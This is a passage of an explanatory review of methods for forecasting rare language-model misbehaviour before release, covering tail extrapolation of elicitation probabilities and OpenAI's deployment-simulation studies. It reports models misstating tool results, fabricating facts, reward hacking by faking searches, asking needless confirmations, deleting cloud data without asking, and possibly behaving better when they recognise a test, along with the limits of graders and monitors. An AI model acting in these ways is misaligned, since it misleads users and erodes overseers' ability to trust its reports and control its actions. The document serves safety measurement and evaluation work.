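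On this line, −ln p at the top 1/n of prompts shrinks by a constant factor each time n grows tenfold. Suppose that in a set of 1,000 prompts, the top 1% have elicitation probabilities of at least one in a million, and the top 0.1% at least 1 in 10,000. The values of −ln p are 13.8 and 9.2, so the factor is two thirds. The forecast is then 6.1 for the top 1 in 10,000 prompts, a probability of about 0.2%, and 4.1 for the top 1 in 100,000, a probability of about 1.7%, or one in 60 attempts. A test that sampled one response to each of the 1,000 prompts would probably not have shown the behaviour at all.

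Such small probabilities are hard to measure by sampling, so in their main experiments Jones and colleagues chose a harmful text in advance and calculated its probability by multiplying the model's probabilities for each token. They generated 100,000 prompts for each of 19 dangerous chemical or biological substances and tested two Claude models and their base models. The evaluation sets had 100 to 1,000 prompts. The simulated deployments had 10,000 to 90,000 prompts in tests of the worst prompt and up to 500,000 in tests of the chance of at least one occurrence.

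For comparison, they fitted a normal distribution to all the scores in the evaluation set, which makes −ln p log-normal. The average errors, in powers of ten, were:

| Quantity forecast | Gumbel line | Log-normal |
|---|---|---|
| Highest elicitation probability | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Share of prompts above a threshold, from 1,000 prompts | 0.76 | 4.04 |
| Chance of at least one occurrence, from 1,000 prompts | 1.3 | 2.5 |

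An average error of 1.7 is a factor of about 50. But the forecast of the highest probability was within a factor of ten 72% of the time, so some much larger errors must have raised the average. The Gumbel line underestimated the highest probability in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for the log-normal fit. For the share of prompts above a threshold, the log-normal error grew from 3.31 to 4.04 as the evaluation set grew from 100 to 1,000 prompts. This is probably because most prompts lie far from the tail, so adding more doesn't correct the shape of the fit in the tail.

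The probability of one fixed text leaves out every other way of giving the same information. In a smaller experiment, Jones and colleagues sampled responses from Claude 3.5 Haiku and looked for a keyword anywhere in each response. They sampled 100 responses per prompt, or 500 where few prompts had produced the keyword. In 75% of cases, the forecasts correctly predicted whether the highest elicitation probability would exceed one half. The method still needs about ten prompts with measurable probabilities. If every prompt has a one-in-a-million chance of producing the keyword, 500 responses per prompt will almost certainly all lack it, leaving no values to fit a line to. Importance sampling of the responses could supply the missing values.

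The method needs more overlap than importance sampling does, because it assumes that evaluation and deployment prompts come from the same distribution. Attackers who adapt their prompts to the model break this assumption, as Jones and colleagues acknowledge. The method also assumes that the line fitted to the highest scores continues beyond the data. If one prompt in 50,000 contains a password that always triggers the behaviour, the ten highest scores among 1,000 ordinary prompts will not reveal it. Jones and colleagues tested the method on simulated deployment prompts that came from the same generator as the evaluation prompts and outnumbered them by at most about three orders of magnitude, so the results measure how well the line extrapolates when the distribution stays the same.

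## Forecasts of behaviour rates tested against deployment

A forecast that works on artificial traffic may still fail with real users, whose requests change from month to month. A developer with a product already in use can test its forecasts against real use. Before release, it replays recent conversations using the new model and records how often each behaviour appears. After release, it compares those rates with the rates in real use. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) report such tests at OpenAI for models in the GPT-5 series in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*.

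### Replaying conversations with a new model

The method, called deployment simulation, starts from conversations with the model currently in use. Williams and colleagues choose user messages uniformly at random and delete everything that follows each chosen message in its conversation. The new model then writes the next response. An automated audit searches these responses for kinds of misbehaviour not yet on the list, and a grader labels each response for every behaviour on the list. The share of responses that show a behaviour is the forecast of its rate. After release, the same grader labels a sample of the new model's real responses.

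This is direct sampling with one response per prompt, so it doesn't depend on assumptions about the shape of a tail. It requires many conversations, and the old ones have to resemble those the new model will have.

The study used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, about 700,000 with GPT-5.4 and about 200,000 each with GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. All four were "Thinking" models, which reason at length before answering. The graders used GPT-5 Thinking to check for 20 behaviours. Eleven were kinds of disallowed content, such as harassment, and nine were mostly forms of deception or evasion, such as misstating what a tool had returned.

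The forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 were retrospective. For GPT-5.4, Williams and colleagues preregistered their forecasts and planned tests, recording them publicly on 6 March 2026, before the release. They then improved the replay software and registered new forecasts on 20 April, which are the ones they tested. Nobody on the team looked at the real outcomes until the next day, but the new forecasts came too late to inform the release.

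### How close the forecasts came

These are some of the GPT-5.4 results, per 100,000 responses:

| Behaviour | GPT-5.2, observed | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Needless requests for confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
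| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The simulation gave good warning of the threefold rise in lies about tools. For the last three behaviours, it forecast rates well below GPT-5.2's, but the real rates rose.

Across all 60 combinations of behaviour and release, forecast and observed rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. OpenAI's announcement of the study, *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), reports a median error of a factor of 1.5, with the largest errors roughly ten times as big.

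The correlation is less impressive than it looks, because some behaviours are over 100 times as common as others and stay that way from one model to the next. For GPT-5.4 alone, the correlation calculated from the published rates is about 0.88 for the simulation and about 0.87 for reusing GPT-5.2's rates. The median error is about a factor of 1.5 for both methods.

The main preregistered hypothesis was that the simulation would beat this assumption of unchanged rates. The test scored each forecast p against the number of cases K among N real responses:

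score = −[ K ln p + (N − K) ln(1 − p) ] / N

A lower score is better. Williams and colleagues averaged the difference in scores over the 20 behaviours. They reversed the signs of the differences in every possible combination to see how often chance would give an average at least as favourable to the simulation. The simulation had the better score on 11 of the 20 behaviours, but its average was slightly worse (p = 0.66), so the data did not support the hypothesis.

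The score depends on absolute numbers of cases, so a few common behaviours largely decided this result. The poor forecast for fabricated facts put the simulation behind by more than its total deficit, and the good forecast for lies about tools made up nearly as much. The registered data also listed GPT-5.2's rate of fabricated facts as 74 per 100,000 instead of 267.7, which made the assumption of no change look worse than it was. Before Williams and colleagues corrected their inputs, p was 0.20.

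They point out that the simulation did better when rates changed a lot, which is when a forecast is most needed. Its forecast was closer to the deployment rate than the old rate was for eight of the 11 behaviours whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, and for three of the other nine. Splitting the behaviours this way favours the simulation, because the old rate must be wrong by a factor of at least 1.5 for every behaviour in the first group. Nobody knows before release which group a behaviour will fall in.

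### Representative and selected prompts

OpenAI's system cards, the safety reports that accompany its models, usually rely on prompts that made earlier models misbehave. Williams and colleagues compared how well these selected prompts and the simulation predicted 27 changes in behaviour rates, covering nine kinds of disallowed content over three releases. In 13 cases, the rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. The simulation correctly predicted the direction of 12 of these changes (92%), while the selected prompts did so for seven (54%).

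Three of the selected prompts' six misses involved extremist content. None of the models produced any on those prompts, so the test could not predict a change in either direction. On the other ten large changes, the simulation was right nine times and the selected prompts seven times. The simulation still did better, but the difference is small for so few cases. On the 14 smaller changes, the simulation was right eight times and the selected prompts nine times, so neither did much better than chance.

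Small changes in rare behaviours are hard for any method to detect. Harassment rose from 56.0 to 63.4 per 100,000 between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. Detecting that rise reliably would take about 1.7 million responses from each model, by the usual formula for comparing two rates.

Selected prompts also don't give a rate directly, so Williams and colleagues fitted a line for each behaviour, relating the share of unsafe responses on the selected prompts to the rate in real use, with both on a logarithmic scale. They had only three earlier models to fit each line, and this weakness shows in the results for help with non-violent crime. The unsafe share on the selected prompts fell from 7.7% for GPT-5.2 to zero for GPT-5.4, which gave an estimated rate of 0.7 per 100,000. The real rate fell only from 13.2 to 11.4, close to the simulation's forecast of 12.0.

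Choosing prompts because earlier models failed on them is like importance sampling without the weights, because nobody knows how much more common such prompts are in the test than in real traffic. A new model can also improve on those prompts and fail on others.

The simulation gave better rate estimates than the selected prompts for six of the nine kinds of content, with p = 0.047 for the average difference in scores. Williams and colleagues don't count this as confirmation of their second hypothesis, because they corrected a mistake in the selected-prompt estimates after seeing the outcomes. The correction improved those estimates and reduced the simulation's advantage.

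### Calculator hacking and the two sources of error

The worst forecast for GPT-5.4 concerned calculator hacking, in which a model uses its web browser tool as a calculator while acting as if it had run a search. OpenAI classes this as reward hacking, meaning behaviour that earns reward in training without doing what the developer intended. It first appeared in GPT-5.1. The forecast rate for GPT-5.4 was 1.7 per 100,000, and the observed rate was 35.2 per 100,000, about 21 times the forecast.

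Sampling error can't explain the gap between the forecast of 1.7 cases per 100,000 responses and the rate of 35.2. In 200,000 replayed responses, roughly the number of GPT-5.2 conversations available, the forecast corresponds to about three cases, while a rate of 35.2 would produce about 70.

To find the cause, Williams and colleagues also replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations with GPT-5.4. Let A be its rate on the old GPT-5.2 conversations, B its rate on its own replayed conversations, and C its observed rate in real use. Then

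A/C = (A/B) × (B/C)

The ratio A/B measures the effect of using older conversations, since the model and replay software are the same in both. The ratio B/C measures how far the replay environment differs from the real product. The two errors can offset each other. For example, if older conversations double the rate and the replay environment cuts it to a quarter, the forecast is half the true rate.

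The replay environment caused most of the largest errors, including most of the error for calculator hacking. With a perfect environment, the largest remaining error for GPT-5.4 would have been a factor of about 2.5. Williams and colleagues suspect the main problem was that their software for generating responses differed from the live product's, and they say they have since fixed this. Tool use is harder to reproduce, because a web search or file read may not return what it did in the original conversation.

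The comparison also bears on a weakness of the method: it replays only one response. The earlier replies in each replayed conversation come from the old model, whereas in deployment the new model's own replies influence what the user says next. GPT-5.4's own conversations contain that influence, so A/B already includes it. Williams and colleagues also tried simulating several turns and found no meaningful improvement. However, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 are similar products, and Williams and colleagues warn against assuming that the small A/B errors would carry over to a much more capable model, which may attract requests that have no counterpart in the old traffic.

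Rates also drifted while a single model was in use, often by more than they changed between successive models. This suggests replaying only the most recent conversations. However, OpenAI also changed the models' instructions during these periods, which may explain some of the drift.

### A threshold for unforeseen behaviours

A grader can count only the behaviours on its list. The third preregistered hypothesis was that GPT-5.4 would show no new type of misaligned behaviour above a certain rate in real use. The statistical task was to find the lowest rate for which a search could support that claim.

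Suppose a new type occurs at rate θ, and auditors reliably notice any type that appears at least m times among N responses. The chance that it appears too few times to notice is

P(fewer than m cases) = Σ C(N, k) θᵏ (1 − θ)^(N−k), with k running from 0 to m − 1

There may be up to M new types, and the audit should miss none of them. Each type therefore gets an equal share, α/M, of the permitted risk α, as in a test of several named behaviours. The threshold is the lowest θ for which the sum above is at most α/M.

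Williams and colleagues chose m = 10, M = 10 and α = 5%, so each type may have at most a 0.5% chance of appearing fewer than ten times. That requires an expected count of about 20. With about 700,000 responses, the threshold is 20/700,000, or about 1 in 35,000 (0.00286%).

If auditors could notice a type from a single case, the expected count would only have to be 5.3, and the threshold would be about 1 in 132,000. Requiring ten cases makes the claim almost four times weaker but the assumption about the auditors more believable. That assumption is still strong, because it requires them to find every type that appears ten times among 700,000 responses. If they could reliably find only types with at least 50 cases, the threshold would rise to about 1 in 10,000.

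The audit of GPT-5.4's real conversations found no new type of misaligned behaviour, which is consistent with the hypothesis. The evidence that such an audit works is one retrospective success, since it would have found calculator hacking before release if run on a simulation of GPT-5.1. Calculator hacking was the most common misaligned behaviour in the study's forecasts for GPT-5.1, so this success is little evidence that an audit would find a type that appears only ten times. Williams and colleagues call this limited evidence.

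The threshold of 1 in 35,000 applies to the search after release. Before release, the team had only about 200,000 GPT-5.2 conversations to replay, and the same formula gives a threshold of about 1 in 10,000. The threshold applies to each type separately, so ten types just below 1 in 35,000 could together appear in about 1 in 3,500 responses.

OpenAI estimates that the method works for behaviours already on the list down to a rate of about 1 in 200,000 messages. For rarer failures, Williams and colleagues suggest oversampling risky conversations and correcting for the oversampling afterwards. This would have the same overlap problems as the splitting and importance sampling methods used to estimate very low rates.

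### The grader and the excluded traffic

The same grader produces both the forecast and the observed rate, with no correction for its errors, so agreement between them doesn't show that either is correct. If the grader misses half of all cases in both samples, the two rates can match while both are half the true rate. The study reused graders that OpenAI had validated for earlier system cards, and an OpenAI model graded the company's other models.

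The measurement of fabricated facts counted most against the simulation in the preregistered test, but it may be the least reliable one. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) says the grader for this behaviour is known to have lower precision, which means more of its flags are false alarms. The graders for misaligned behaviour also read the model's private reasoning, so they would miss more if future models reasoned less openly.

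The study excluded temporary chats, conversations with attached files, users who don't let OpenAI use their data to improve its models, and all use by OpenAI employees, Enterprise customers and API developers. The forecasts and observed rates come from the same filtered traffic, so the comparison is fair, but neither applies to ChatGPT as a whole. Harmful requests may be more common in temporary chats, since people making them have an obvious reason to prefer those chats.

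### Replaying public conversations

Outside researchers can't obtain OpenAI's private conversations, so Williams and colleagues repeated the simulation with 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024. WildChat users got free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in return for agreeing to have their conversations published.

Forecasts made with WildChat were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for those made with recent private conversations. The WildChat forecasts correctly identified which of two models would show less of a behaviour 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. WildChat provides weaker evidence than the private data, but its conversations are two or three years old and many are very short.

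*Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) extended the comparison to five OpenAI models. The correlation between WildChat rates and real rates was 0.65, and 95% of the predictions were within a factor of about 11 of the real rate. GPT-5.1 also showed calculator hacking in WildChat conversations at a rate similar to its real one, although no earlier model in those conversations had shown it. Behaviour that depends more on the new model than on the prompt can therefore appear in old conversations.

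Sheahan and Carroll report prediction errors about 37 times as large for six behaviours connected with tools and longer tasks as for the rest. This must be a different measure from the average error factor of 3.6 that they give for all eight misaligned behaviours. Those eight include these six, and an error factor can't be below 1, so a 37-fold difference would put the average well above 3.6. Larger errors for the six are plausible on either measure, because WildChat contains few conversations of this kind.

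Outsiders usually can't see a model's private reasoning. Hiding it from the grader raised the average error for misaligned behaviours from 3.6 to 4.0. The error rose most for concealed uncertainty, where it roughly tripled.

Sheahan and Carroll also used 10,000 WildChat prompts to compare 15 models from four developers, with GPT-5.4 classifying each response as misaligned or not. The ranking closely matched one from Petri, Anthropic's tool for testing models in invented scenarios. Sheahan and Carroll acknowledge that an OpenAI grader may favour OpenAI models. A second grader gave nearly the same ranking, but it was also an OpenAI model, so this check can't rule out that both have the same bias.

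### Later system cards and outside use

In July 2026, OpenAI used the method to forecast how GPT-5.6 Sol would behave in ChatGPT. Replaying GPT-5.5's own conversations with GPT-5.5 gave a median error of 1.2 for disallowed content and 1.5 for misaligned behaviour. These figures measure only the replay environment. OpenAI had also published forecasts for GPT-5.5, but could not fairly compare them with the outcomes because it had since changed the replay software too much.

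The forecasts for GPT-5.6 Sol included a rise in disallowed sexual content from 0.05% to 0.07% of responses, and no calculator hacking. OpenAI tested each change at the 10% significance level without correcting for the number of behaviours. If none of 20 behaviours had really changed, such tests would still flag up to two on average by chance.

Coding agents are harder to replay, because one task can involve hundreds of tool calls that read or change files. Letting an unreleased model act on live systems could also cause the damage the test is meant to predict. Williams and colleagues used a second language model to simulate the tools' responses. They gave it a copy of the code as it stood at the time, the original run, a database of earlier tool calls and read-only access to network services. Another model, asked to pick the real run from a pair, chose the simulated one 11.6% of the time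 without these aids and 49.5% with all of them, where 50% is chance.

This kind of simulation, run on OpenAI employees' coding tasks, predicted that GPT-5.6 Sol would take serious misaligned actions, such as deleting cloud data without asking, more often than GPT-5.5 had. Monitoring of the model's use inside the company found an increase of similar size.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a simulation with 54,218 internal coding tasks. The monitor flagged serious misaligned actions in 34 of Astra's runs and 73 of GPT-5.6 Sol's. It found no actions of the highest severity, those that form part of a broader misaligned plan. The rule of three puts the 95% upper bound on their rate at about 1 in 18,000 for tasks like these, assuming the monitor would have caught them.

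Astra may also have behaved better because it recognised the test. In the original study, GPT-5.2 classified 5.4% of real ChatGPT conversations, 5.1% of simulated ones and nearly all conventional evaluations as tests. In the coding simulation, Astra's reasoning showed awareness of being evaluated in 9.6% of runs, compared with 2.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.76% in the original traffic, which came from several models. When OpenAI left out every task where either model showed such awareness, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol, although this excluded only the cases in which a model stated its suspicion.

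As of early October 2026, no outside group appears to have repeated OpenAI's comparison of forecasts with real rates. The nearest published work is *Screen Before You Serve* (2026), which describes how Nubank, a Brazilian digital bank, simulates customer-service conversations before changing its AI agents. Batches of 100 conversations took under ten minutes and revealed failed tool calls and a faulty server configuration. A batch of 100 with no failures rules out only failure rates above about 3%. Nubank relies on live tests with customers to decide what to deploy.
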